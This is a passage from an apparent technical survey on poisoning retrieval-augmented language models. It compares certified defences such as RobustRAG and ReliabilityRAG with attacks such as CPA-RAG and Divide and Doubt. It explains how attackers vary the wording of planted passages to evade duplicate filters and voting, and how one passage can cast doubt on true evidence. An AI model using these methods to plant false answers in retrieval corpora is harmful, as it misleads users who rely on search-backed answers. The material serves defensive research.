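| 0.6 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The instruction helped Haiku when dependence was high, because Haiku had been overcounting. At full dependence, three agreeing reports from one source should count as one, but Haiku counted them as 2.9. Two older open models overcounted even more, with Qwen2.5-32B counting them as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. The instruction removed almost all of Haiku's error at full dependence but roughly tripled its error when the reports were independent.

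Without the instruction, Luna instead repeated the starting probability in more than half of its answers. With independent reports, the instruction lowered its average squared error from 0.079 to 0.065, even though Luna almost never gave the rule's answer unless it equaled the starting probability. At other levels of dependence, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sol reasoned at low effort, so the differences between models may be due as much to these settings as to the models themselves.

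A gentler note avoided most of the harm. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that the value of other reports depends on how they arose, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount. Across all four models and all levels of dependence, it raised average squared error by at most 0.0002. It also helped less, lowering Haiku's error at full dependence by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. An operator can choose between them by testing both on questions with known answers.

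In a separate set of cases, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with an exact copy or a paraphrase of another and labelled its origin. The leading models, Opus and Sol, gave copies and paraphrases almost the same weight, so rewording did not mislead them here. Such models therefore probably have more difficulty finding out which reports share an origin than weighing them. Retrieved passages come without a reliability figure or a measure of dependence, and an attacker would not reveal that the planted passages have the same author.

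### Identifying a shared origin without using it

Even when a model can identify a shared origin, it may not use that knowledge in its answer. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical trials, which often lead to several publications. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the initial evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. Two further papers were a later analysis of the same trial and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

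In one task, the model saw both papers and had to say which was independent of the initial evidence. In another, it saw the initial evidence with one paper added and had to assess the claim, including whether the added paper independently corroborated it. The tasks were separate calls, so the model could not see its earlier answer.

GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, picked the independent trial in all 30 calls across three medical claims. It also handled literal repetition correctly in all 45 calls. But in the assessment task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 calls. Qwen3 4B and Ministral 3 8B, two small open models, made the same mistake in some cases where they had identified the independent trial, though many of their replies were unusable.

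A later analysis of the same trial can add information, such as longer follow-up, and may justify somewhat more confidence, but it is an error to count it as a second trial. Testing three claims shows that this error can happen but not how common it is, because five repeated calls on one claim are not five separate tests.

On two further claims, an instruction to group papers by trial cut GPT-5.5's mistaken credit from four calls in five to none, and the model still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B made the mistake in every call, with or without the instruction. Ministral 3 8B went from five mistakes to none on one claim and gave no usable answers on the other.

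Kawada and Kellis found an even wider gap between judging and using an answer. They gave 12 open models logic problems with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When a solution that a model had judged invalid in one call appeared as a suggestion in another, the model still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. A system that asks a model to check passages should therefore remove rejected passages from the context, because the model may otherwise use them.

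### When variety strengthens a planted claim

These results show a weakness in selecting passages for variety. Rewording copies of a false report helps them get past the filter and can also make them more persuasive to the model. Going by phi4's figures for invented people, the model would accept a false report 90% of the time if it saw three copies, 21% if the filter kept only one, and 97% if the attacker reworded the copies so that all three passed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding figures are 76%, 64% and 100%.

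Metales and colleagues tested such a filter in a simulated stream of news claims. Showing the judge only one report from each detected group of copies cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from 57% to 33%, and Pro's from 63% to 47%. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by at most 4.2 percentage points on average across the four judges. It failed to link any reworded copies, and phi4 accepted 67% of those lies with or without it.

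A cap on passages per publisher has a similar side effect, because it forces the attacker to spread a claim over several sites, which makes the claim more convincing to some readers. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the lies when three copies came from three different outlets, but none when all three came from the same outlet. If the attacker controls enough sites, the passages that remain under the cap will therefore look like independent agreement.

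How far this applies to the best current models is unknown. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed reports almost perfectly when the origins were labelled, but none of these experiments tested them on reworded reports with the origins hidden. The figures for phi4 and Gemini also come from prompts in which no passage contradicted the lie. In real use, clean passages may contradict the planted ones, and Naphade's results suggest that even one such passage makes repetition less effective. A selection rule that fills every place with varied passages that agree with each other removes that protection.

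## Answering from separated passages and combining the results

In the experiments on weighing agreement, the model read all the reports at once. Another design has the model answer separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers by a fixed rule. A planted passage then affects only the answer from its own group. For some questions, researchers can prove that a few bad answers cannot change the final answer, a property called certified robustness.

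### How one passage changes the use of another

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the internal representation of each token draw on the tokens before it. A planted passage can therefore alter how the model represents a clean passage later in the prompt. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* compared ordinary attention with a version that blocks attention between documents. With ordinary attention, the model was significantly less likely to answer correctly from its representations of the clean documents.

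A passage's text can also undermine the other passages. It may contain an instruction to the model or, as in CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE, a claim that the correct answer is outdated. If the model reads each passage separately, that text corrupts only one of several answers.

Processing passages separately can cause a true correction to be outvoted. If four older pages give an old figure and one new page reports the revised figure, the old figure wins the vote, and the model never processes the new page together with the pages it corrects.

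### Grouping passages and combining the answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system of this kind called RobustRAG. It splits the k retrieved passages into groups of ω consecutively ranked passages, which gives k/ω groups, rounded up. By default, each group has one passage. The language model receives the question with one group at a time and replies with an answer or "I don't know". If k′ of the passages are planted, they can affect at most k′ groups.

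For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Free text is harder to count, since "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so that a planted passage cannot raise a count by repeating a name. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

μ = min(α · n, β)

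where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3. The reader then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone, in alphabetical order and without the passages.

Suppose eight of ten passages yield an answer to the question about OpenAI's CEO. Six name Sam Altman, one names co-founder Greg Brockman, and the planted passage yields "Tim Cook". The threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the filter keeps only Sam Altman. If only five passages had yielded an answer, the threshold would have been 1, and the filter would have kept Tim Cook after a single mention. The reader would then have seen both names without their counts. With these settings, the filter reliably removes a name from one planted passage only when at least six passages yield an answer.

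The second method combines predictions while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, separately for each group, and the system adds up these probabilities. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages. No probability exceeds 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. This method suits longer texts, where keywords lose too much information, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

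The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten passages from Google Search. In the attacks, one of the ten passages was planted.

| Measure | No defence | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| Success of an instruction attack | 93% | 10% | 6% |
| Success of false text | 38% | 9% | 5% |
| Certified accuracy, one planted passage | None | 31% | 36% |

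The largest gain is against instructions planted in documents, which limits on sources do least to stop. The study's reader models are old and small, and current models may resist such instructions better without help. But the protection comes from the rule for combining answers, so it does not depend on the reader model detecting an attack.

### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one question. It assumes a particular reader with deterministic output, fixed settings, and the k passages that retrieval returns when nothing is poisoned. The attacker may insert up to k′ passages with any content at any rank, which pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked clean passages. The attacker may also know everything about the system. If r′ is the system's answer under such an attack, a is the correct answer and M is a quality score, the certificate guarantees that

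M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every possible r′

When M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means no attack of this size can make the answer wrong. A certified accuracy of 31% means that 31% of the test questions have this guarantee.

For a majority vote, the proof only requires counting. With the k′ lowest-ranked passages set aside, the correct answer must lead the runner-up by more than k′ votes, because k′ planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. Suppose the votes from the ten clean passages are, from first to last, Altman, Altman, Brockman, Altman, "I don't know", Altman, Altman, "I don't know", Altman, Altman.

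| Planted passages | Clean votes left for Altman | Clean votes left for Brockman | Lead | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |

This vote withstands three planted passages. With four, an attacker promoting Brockman wins by five votes to four, and one promoting Tim Cook gets a tie. The guarantee has to hold for whichever wrong answer is easiest to promote, so a mistake in a single clean passage can lower the number of planted passages it allows.

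Keyword counting needs a longer check. The software sorts the keywords into those that survive any attack, those that cannot survive, and uncertain ones, whose survival depends on what the attacker does. It then runs the reader on every possible combination and records the worst answer. If more than about 15 keywords are uncertain, it stops and reports no guarantee.

The certificate is useful for testing a system, but it cannot label live answers, because the calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer, and an operator facing a real question has neither. The proof also assumes that the poison occupancy, the number of planted passages that reach the reader, is at most k′. It does not limit the number in the corpus or prevent the retriever from returning more than k′ of them.

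Certified accuracy is usually well below the accuracy under actual attacks. In the tests with Llama 2, the keyword method answered 55% of questions correctly under either attack, but only 31% were certified. Larger groups of passages give the model more evidence for each answer but leave fewer votes. For Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in clean accuracy but lowered the certified share. With five of ten passages planted, certified accuracy was zero.

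Isolating passages works poorly for questions that need several documents, because no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues studied questions that one passage can answer, and suggested splitting harder ones into steps. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two articles, Li and colleagues found that a short-answer version of RobustRAG gave no protection. The attack succeeded on 75.1% of exposed questions with the defense and 73.5% without it.

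### Choosing the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. The language model then receives the full text of the trusted documents together, so it can write a long answer without reducing them to keywords.

The reader answers from each document alone, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know". A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. The system draws a graph with one point per document and a line between two documents when this probability is at least 0.5. It then finds a maximum independent set, the largest group of documents with no line between any two of them. With up to 20 documents, a computer can check every group in milliseconds.

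If several groups are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. Suppose the documents at ranks 1 and 3 name Sam Altman and planted documents at ranks 2 and 4 name Tim Cook. The system picks the documents at ranks 1 and 3. If the planted documents were at ranks 1 and 4 and the clean ones at ranks 2 and 3, the system would pick the planted ones.

Shen and colleagues justify preferring high ranks by arguing that search engines have fought manipulation for two decades, which makes the top places hard to take. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate rank, and do not rely on it. Which assumption is better depends on the retriever. In a system that ranks by embedding similarity, an attacker who copies the question into a passage often gets it ranked first, so a preference for high ranks would help the attacker. The tests in *ReliabilityRAG* do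 not settle which assumption is better, because the researchers reordered Google's results with a relevance model and then put the planted document at ranks they chose.

The guarantee has two versions. The first assumes that the contradiction checks are perfect and that fewer than half the documents are planted. The largest consistent set then contains exactly the clean documents. The clean documents all agree, and each planted one contradicts all of them, so a consistent set that includes a planted document can contain only planted documents and is therefore smaller.

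The other version allows errors in the checks, but at most a fifth of the documents may be planted. Let m be the number of clean documents, ε₁ the rate at which the checker finds a contradiction between two clean answers, and ε₂ the rate at which it misses one between a clean and a planted answer. For constants μ below ½ and δ between 0 and 1, the theorem requires

ε₁ < μ / m and ε₂ < [(1 − μ)m − 1] / [(1 + δ)em]

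where e is about 2.718. The probability that the selected set contains no planted document then approaches 1 exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = ¼, the checker may wrongly report a contradiction in at most 1.6% of clean pairs, and may miss up to about 25% of real ones.

The limit on false contradictions is hard to meet. The checker that Shen and colleagues use classifies about 91% of sentence pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores cover agreement and neutrality as well as contradiction, so they are not directly comparable with ε₁ and ε₂. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. In simulations with 5% false contradictions, planted documents rarely entered the selected set until they made up about three of 10 documents or seven of 20.

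A more serious weakness is the assumption that errors occur independently from pair to pair. If eight clean documents all yield "Sam Altman", the checker makes the same comparison with the planted answer eight times, and if it misses the contradiction once, it will probably miss it every time. Shen and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, in which the planted document leads to the answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The checker seldom treats this as contradicting A. The planted document entered the selected set more often, but overall accuracy did not fall, because the reader, given the selected documents together, usually chose A.

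The main experiments planted one instruction among ten documents. The next table gives results for GPT-4o mini. A language model judged the short answers as right or wrong and scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | Short answers: clean | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 | Biographies: clean | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
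| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when no documents were poisoned, and its advantage over the keyword method was largest for biographies. With Mistral 7B and ten documents, its extra steps raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

False text did much less damage than instructions in the same set-up. Without a defence, accuracy was 58.6% with the planted passage at rank 1 and 63.6% at rank 10. A single false claim among nine other passages has limited influence on this model, so the defence has less damage to repair.

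Shen and colleagues also varied the number of planted instructions. When the four lowest-ranked of ten documents contained them, Mistral 7B answered about 52% of news questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and about 26% with RobustRAG. For this test, they replaced every document that lacked the correct answer with a reworded version of one that had it. The clean majority therefore included paraphrases that shared a source but counted as separate votes. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the number of planted documents, but an attacker can also create extra votes by rewording one document.

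### Sampling from a longer list

Checking every group becomes impractical with hundreds of documents. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples, has the reader answer from each one, and applies the contradiction graph to the samples. In the tests, it drew 20 samples of two documents each from a list of 50. The chance of drawing a document fell by a tenth with each step down the ranking.

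If planted documents carry a share w of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability (1 − w)². When this exceeds one half, clean samples are likely to be in the majority, and the chance that they are not is at most

exp(−2T[(1 − w)² − ½]²)

where T is the number of samples. For w = 0.1 and T = 20, this comes to about 2%. The rule for choosing among the samples can still make its own errors.

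The effect of poisoned documents therefore depends heavily on their rank. With the weights used in the tests, the top document carries about 10% of the total weight, the top four about 35%, and the bottom twenty together less than 4%. Twenty poisoned documents at the bottom of the list would have little effect, but four at the top would remove the guarantee, because only about 43% of the samples would contain no poisoned documents.

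The measured rate for a planted document in first place was much higher than the 2%. With Mistral 7B, the document entered the final selection on 61.4% of news questions, compared with 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. Shen and colleagues point out that many retrieved documents are irrelevant. Once the system drops them, a planted document at the top makes up a much larger share of what remains. Even so, accuracy with the planted document in first place was 55%, compared with 39% for an undefended reader.

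### Defences in the embedding space and in attention

Two other methods limit how passages combine without collecting separate answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 subsets of three. It joins the three embeddings in each subset into one long list of numbers. For each subset, it finds the distance within which more than half of all the subsets lie, and it selects the subset for which this distance is smallest. The reader then receives a weighted average of the selected subset's three embeddings, with more weight on passages closer to the question.

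If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, a majority. If two are planted, only 20 are clean, and the guarantee no longer applies. The tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages out of eight, so the guarantee may not cover some of them. The proof that the central subset is clean also assumes that clean and planted texts are far enough apart in the embedding space, which an attacker would try to prevent.

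The certificate in *PRA-RAG* limits the angle by which the selected representation can move, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which allows a large change in meaning. The measured protection was much better than this bound suggests, with the attack's success rate falling from 46% to 1% and accuracy under attack rising from 26% to 62%. In the same test, RobustRAG had a 9% attack success rate and 66% accuracy, but it took 27 seconds per question, compared with 6 for PRA-RAG.

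Sparse document attention (SDAG), the defence proposed in the study of attention, keeps all the documents in one prompt but stops tokens in one document from attending to tokens in another. The question and the answer can still attend to every document. SDAG needs no training, but it requires control over the model's attention, so it can't be used with models available only through an online service. It also has no certificate, since a persuasive document can still influence the answer and nothing limits how much.

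The next table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, with five documents in the context.

| Planted documents | Attack success, ordinary attention | Attack success, SDAG | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 17% | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 52% | 39% | 25% | 23% |

The protection weakens sharply with a second planted document. Without poison, SDAG lowered accuracy, though a short period of fine-tuning restored it.

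The explanation for the gain is incomplete. In the main test with one planted document, that document came last, just before the question. A token can attend only to earlier text, so the planted document could not have affected how the model processed the clean ones, even with ordinary attention. SDAG must have helped in some other way in this test, perhaps by preventing the model from using the clean documents as context when it processed the planted one. The results were similar when the planted document came first or at a random place.

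### When planted passages stop being a minority

All the guarantees depend on the planted passages being outnumbered, and retrieval can break that condition. Li and colleagues tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG with five passages, up to three of them planted. Their short-answer version checked only whether two answers matched, which made the largest consistent set the passages that gave the most common answer. Both systems therefore chose the most common answer and gave identical results.

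Voting lowered the attack's success rate only from 57.6% to 51.2% over all exposed questions. It also cut clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%, probably because a 7-billion-parameter reader often gets the answer wrong from a single passage. The results varied greatly with the number of planted passages in the context. The middle column of the next table shows the rule for certifying a majority vote, applied to a context of five passages.

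| Planted among five | What a certificate would require | Attack success with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The correct answer leads by at least two among the four clean passages | 22.8% |
| 2 | All three clean passages give the correct answer | 51.9% |
| 3 | Impossible, since two clean votes cannot lead by more than three | 59.1% |

These failures do not contradict the certificates. With three planted passages, no certificate can exist. With two, the planted passages are still a minority, but a certificate requires every clean passage to be useful, which is a demanding condition for ordinary retrieval. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected for Natural Questions, only 31% of the documents contained the correct answer word for word. If the share was similar here, two planted passages would typically outvote the one clean passage that had the right answer, because the other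 two clean passages would lack it.

Some of the increase from 22.8% to 59.1% may come from differences between the questions, because the table groups them by how many planted passages reached the context. All three planted passages are more likely to reach it when few clean passages match the question, and such questions are harder even without planted passages. Li and colleagues ran a controlled test that rules out this explanation, but it covered only the undefended reader and their own detector, not the vote.

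Voting worked somewhat better when the planted passages had to be retrieved by keyword search and formed a majority less often. In that setting, the attack succeeded on 41.7% of exposed questions with voting and 51.3% without it.

### One vote per publisher or origin

Diverse selection and voting could make up for each other's weaknesses. A limit on sources can keep planted passages in the minority, and voting makes that minority less harmful. With voting, attack success was 36.3 points lower on questions with one planted passage than on those with three. The corresponding difference for the undefended reader in Li and colleagues' controlled test was 9.4 points. Even if harder questions account for half of the 36.3 points, the remainder is about twice the difference without voting.

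The experiments above all count passages, and none tests diversification followed by one vote per publisher. Xiang and colleagues leave it to future work to reduce the number of planted passages before the vote, and Shen and colleagues suggest using their document selection before another robust method. The arguments for and against combining diversification with publisher voting therefore rest on how each works.

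Only some kinds of diversity are compatible with voting. In a vote, agreement among clean passages counts as support for an answer, but MMR may discard several passages that agree on the correct answer. Balancing viewpoints is worse, because it gives each answer the same number of passages, so the vote ties. Limiting the number of passages per publisher avoids both problems, because passages from different publishers can still agree.

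MMR also invalidates a step in the proof of RobustRAG's certificate, which relies on inserted passages pushing out only the lowest-ranked clean ones. Under MMR, a planted passage can push out a highly ranked clean passage that resembles it, and each later choice may then change. With a publisher limit, the order of the clean passages stays the same as long as the attacker cannot post on the clean publishers' sites.

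Suppose the context holds ten passages. Five come from one site that the attacker controls and name Tim Cook. Four other sites each contribute one passage naming Sam Altman, and a fifth contributes an irrelevant page. A vote by passage goes to Cook, five to four. If the model instead gives one answer per publisher, using all of that publisher's passages together, the vote goes to Altman, four to one, and he would still win if the attacker had three sites. RobustRAG's groups would not have this effect, because they consist of passages that are neighbours in the ranking. With groups of two, the attacker's five passages would be spread over at least three groups.

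Grouping by publisher also lets the reader combine passages from the same site, which helps when a question needs two of them. But a single planted page can corrupt the publisher's whole vote. For example, on a wiki that anyone can edit, one false article would be grouped with all the accurate ones.

A certificate over passages becomes a certificate over sources only if each group contains everything that one party controls. k′ then limits how many parties the attacker can control, and the attacker gains nothing by publishing more pages. If passages are grouped by domain name and one party owns four domains, that party has four votes, so a guarantee that assumes at most three corrupted groups does not apply.

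An attacker can also gain votes through other people's sites. In the battery example, the company controls none of the six news sites that reprinted its press release, but its claim would still receive six votes. If the press release was false, all six sites would have to count as corrupted for the guarantee to hold. Grouping by origin gives the six reprints one vote in total, which a laboratory's own test could match.

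Merging groups in this way also removes clean votes. If the attacker controls s of g groups, the clean groups can lead by at most g − s votes. That lead has to exceed s, so a certificate is possible only if the attacker controls fewer than half the groups. AI search engines cite an average of only 3.4 domains per answer, by the count given earlier. With three groups, one of them corrupted, a certificate would require both of the others to give the correct answer. If those two had copied the same agency story, they would count as one group and no certificate would be possible. A system that votes by origin therefore has to retrieve from many more sites than it would need to write the answer.

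## Coordinated attackers who write varied documents

Near-duplicate filters, MMR and models that discount copies all depend on planted passages resembling one another. In ordinary attacks, they usually do. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets, and in 896 of them the planted passages lay closer to one another in the embedding space than to the clean passages. But an attacker who expects such a comparison can vary the passages, and language models make this easy.

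### One false answer in six wordings

Lee and Kim's benchmark, released in July 2026, contains 2,982 sets of planted passages, one per question. Each set has six differently worded passages, each about 100 words long, that support the same false answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the passages. Qwen2.5-72B checked them and rejected any set in which three or more passages supported only the correct answer.

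Lee and Kim measure the overlap between two passages by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Within the released sets, overlap averages 0.32 and is at most 0.60. Two passages with 70 distinct words each would have an overlap of 0.32 if they shared 34 of them. For comparison, they also built sets of six nearly identical passages for 500 of the questions, then ran several filters on both kinds of set.

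| Filter | Sets of copies flagged | Varied sets flagged | Honest pairs on one topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

The word filter missed every varied set, partly because its threshold equals the highest overlap these sets reach. An embedding filter with a cutoff of 0.95 caught most of them, but it would also flag some honest passages. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs, and this filter would wrongly flag about 0.8 pairs per question. A cutoff of 0.90 would wrongly flag more than five.

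Lee and Kim then bypassed retrieval, a method they call forced exposure, to test how the wording affects the reader, Qwen2.5-72B. Every context held six planted passages, two passages that supported the correct answer, and two fillers. They sorted the replies into the same four classes as before, and they call a reply that gives the attacker's answer a hijack. If a reply contained both the correct answer and the attacker's, they counted the one that came first.

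| Outcome | Six copies | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Abstention | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Drift | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varied wording raised the hijack rate by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4), but it did not make the reader wrong more often. An attacker who only wants to prevent correct answers would have done slightly better with the copies.

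The high rate of drift with copies is odd, since six copies of one claim give the reader only one false answer to repeat. Faulty labels may be part of the cause. In about a third of the candidate sets, Lee and Kim changed the recorded target because the passages mostly supported a different answer. Any mismatch that remained among the copies would count as drift and make the copies look less effective than they were. Errors in the varied sets shift the comparison the other way, by making varied documents look less effective. The researchers read 100 of the released sets and found that 76 fully supported the target. On those 76, the hijack rate for this reader was 7.7 points above its average.

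A more serious limitation is that the attacker holds six of the ten places in every context, so the test measures the effect of wording only when planted passages are already the majority. A cap on passages per source is meant to prevent such a majority, and wording may matter less when a context has two planted passages and six clean ones. In the benchmark's test with a normal ranking stage, about four of the ten passages were planted, and five readers gave the attacker's answer on 15% to 22% of questions. Lee and Kim did not repeat that test with copies.

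### Several models as writers

Lee and Kim's passages paraphrase a shared template, so they differ more in vocabulary than in content. *CPA-RAG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies its passages by using several language models to write them. For each passage, the attack picks GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek at random and gives it one of several writing instructions. Randomly chosen models then rewrite the text for up to five rounds. The attack keeps a version only if it stays close to the question according to three public retrievers and still leads a stand-in model to the false answer.

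With five planted passages per question and GPT-4o answering, CPA-RAG succeeded on 92% of Natural Questions targets at k = 5 and 81% at k = 10, compared with 83% and 70% for PoisonedRAG. Much of CPA-RAG's success came from using several models to write the passages. When a single model wrote them all, success at k = 5 was between 51% and 62%, even if that model was GPT-4o itself.

The mixture also helped the attack withstand a filter for duplicate text, which cut CPA-RAG's success by 6.5% and PoisonedRAG's by 19.2%. Against RobustRAG, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of five retrieved passages was planted, and on 97% when all five were.

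This variety is a by-product of random choices, because CPA-RAG checks each passage without comparing it to the others in its set. Its repetition rate was 0.33, about half that of PoisonedRAG but twice that of natural text. When Chen and colleagues later tested CPA-RAG against TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar passages, the attack succeeded on only 3% to 10% of HotpotQA questions.

### A different argument in every passage

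Chen and colleagues designed their own attack, Divide and Doubt, to control variety across the whole set of passages. With a budget of five passages, the attack uses four to support the false answer directly. Before writing each one, GPT-5 mini chooses a document style and a line of support that no earlier passage has used. A small second model checks that the passage follows this plan and makes the false answer clear on its own.

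A program then measures overlap with ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. No pair may score above 0.25, and the average may not exceed 0.22. If a set fails, the writer revises only the passages that caused the failure, and the checks start again.

The fifth passage casts doubt on the kind of evidence that favours the true answer, for instance by describing it as narrow in scope or uncertain in origin. It then presents the false answer as the result of a later or independent check. It never names the true answer, because a reply containing both answers counts as a failed attack in the study. The reader cannot verify the passage's claim of independent origin.

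Chen and colleagues tested three readers with no defence and with each of eight defences, for 27 combinations per dataset. On HotpotQA, average attack success was 53.4% with PoisonedRAG and 67.4% with Divide and Doubt. The next table gives averages over the three readers for an attacker without access to the retriever.

| System | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA: Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions: Divide and Doubt |
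|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| RAGuard | 5.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 81.0% |
| Astute RAG | 48.0% | 63.0% | 32.3% | 37.7% |
| InstructRAG | 79.0% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 83.7% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3% | 69.7% | 49.7% | 44.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| RAGDefender | 92.0% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

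TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and RAGuard, which all filter suspicious passages, account for about 86% of the total increase on HotpotQA. Without a defence, the two attacks were almost equal. So variety mainly helped planted passages get past filters here, whereas in Lee and Kim's test it also made the reader model more likely to give the false answer. The studies can differ because PoisonedRAG's passages are not exact copies, and because an attack that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve. On Natural Questions, the average gain was smaller, from 54.1% to 60.6%.

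Chen and colleagues rebuilt the passages without one or both of the overlap limits to measure how much the limits contribute. The results are averages over both datasets and over attackers with and without access to the retriever, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reader.

| Limits on overlap | Planted passages that survive the first filter | Success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG | Success with no defence |
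|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pair and average | 90.5% | 43.6% | 93.0% |
| Highest pair only | 90.3% | 43.8% | 93.0% |
| Average only | 81.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| None | 42.9% | 26.5% | 94.8% |

The limit on the most similar pair accounts for nearly all of the two limits' effect on attack success. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because the main experiments, with the same reader, defences and datasets, give an average of about 33% for the full attack, ten points below the 43.6% here. Results may vary that much between sets of passages. Removing both limits lowered success by 17 points, which is not much larger than this gap.

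Replacing one direct passage with the doubt passage raised the attack's average success rate by 6.4 to 7.3 percentage points at every budget from two to five passages. With five passages, the rate rose from 57.4% to 64.7%. These averages cover all the systems, both datasets and all three readers. Part of the attack's strength therefore comes from giving passages different roles, and a rule that compares wording would count that variety in the passages' favor.

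The conditions favoured the attacker. The poison budget and k were both five, so planted passages could fill the entire context, and on HotpotQA they nearly did. In a related run, Contriever returned 98.4% of the planted passages. When they fill the context, there are no clean passages for a filter to keep or a vote to count. When the researchers switched to the DPR retriever, which returned about half of the planted passages, attack success fell from 88% to 74% with no defence and from 30% to 20% against TrustRAG. Changing the retriever also changes which clean passages are returned, which may explain part of the drop. All three readers are small open models, and each dataset supplied only 100 questions.

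### How different planted passages can be

Planted passages can differ only so much, because each must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to return it. Suppose every planted passage has similarity c to the question, and the passages otherwise scatter in random directions. The similarity between two of them is then about c². *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) used a corpus in which a passage needed a similarity of about 0.68 to the question to reach the top ten. Two planted passages could therefore both reach the top ten with a similarity to each other of only about 0.46. In the worked example for MMR, a similarity below 0.48 between planted passages was enough for the attacker to take every place.

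Divide and Doubt varies its planted passages more than PoisonedRAG does, but less than an attacker could. The average similarity between its passages, measured with Contriever, was 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.63 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for PoisonedRAG.

Pathak and Sharma tested larger spreads by placing ten points around a target question in the embedding space. A filter that detects bursts of similar new documents caught the tight groups. Moderately spread groups passed the filter and still filled the top ten results, while very wide groups began to drop out. Adding a check for whether the new documents match the same sample questions reduced the attacker's undetected share to 4.5 of the ten places.

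Most of these attacks were points in the embedding space rather than real sentences, which may be harder to place so precisely. The tested defences also had no record of who uploaded each document. Even a classifier trained on thousands of examples caught only 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because honest uploads on a niche subject form the same kind of group.

### Agreement inside a single document

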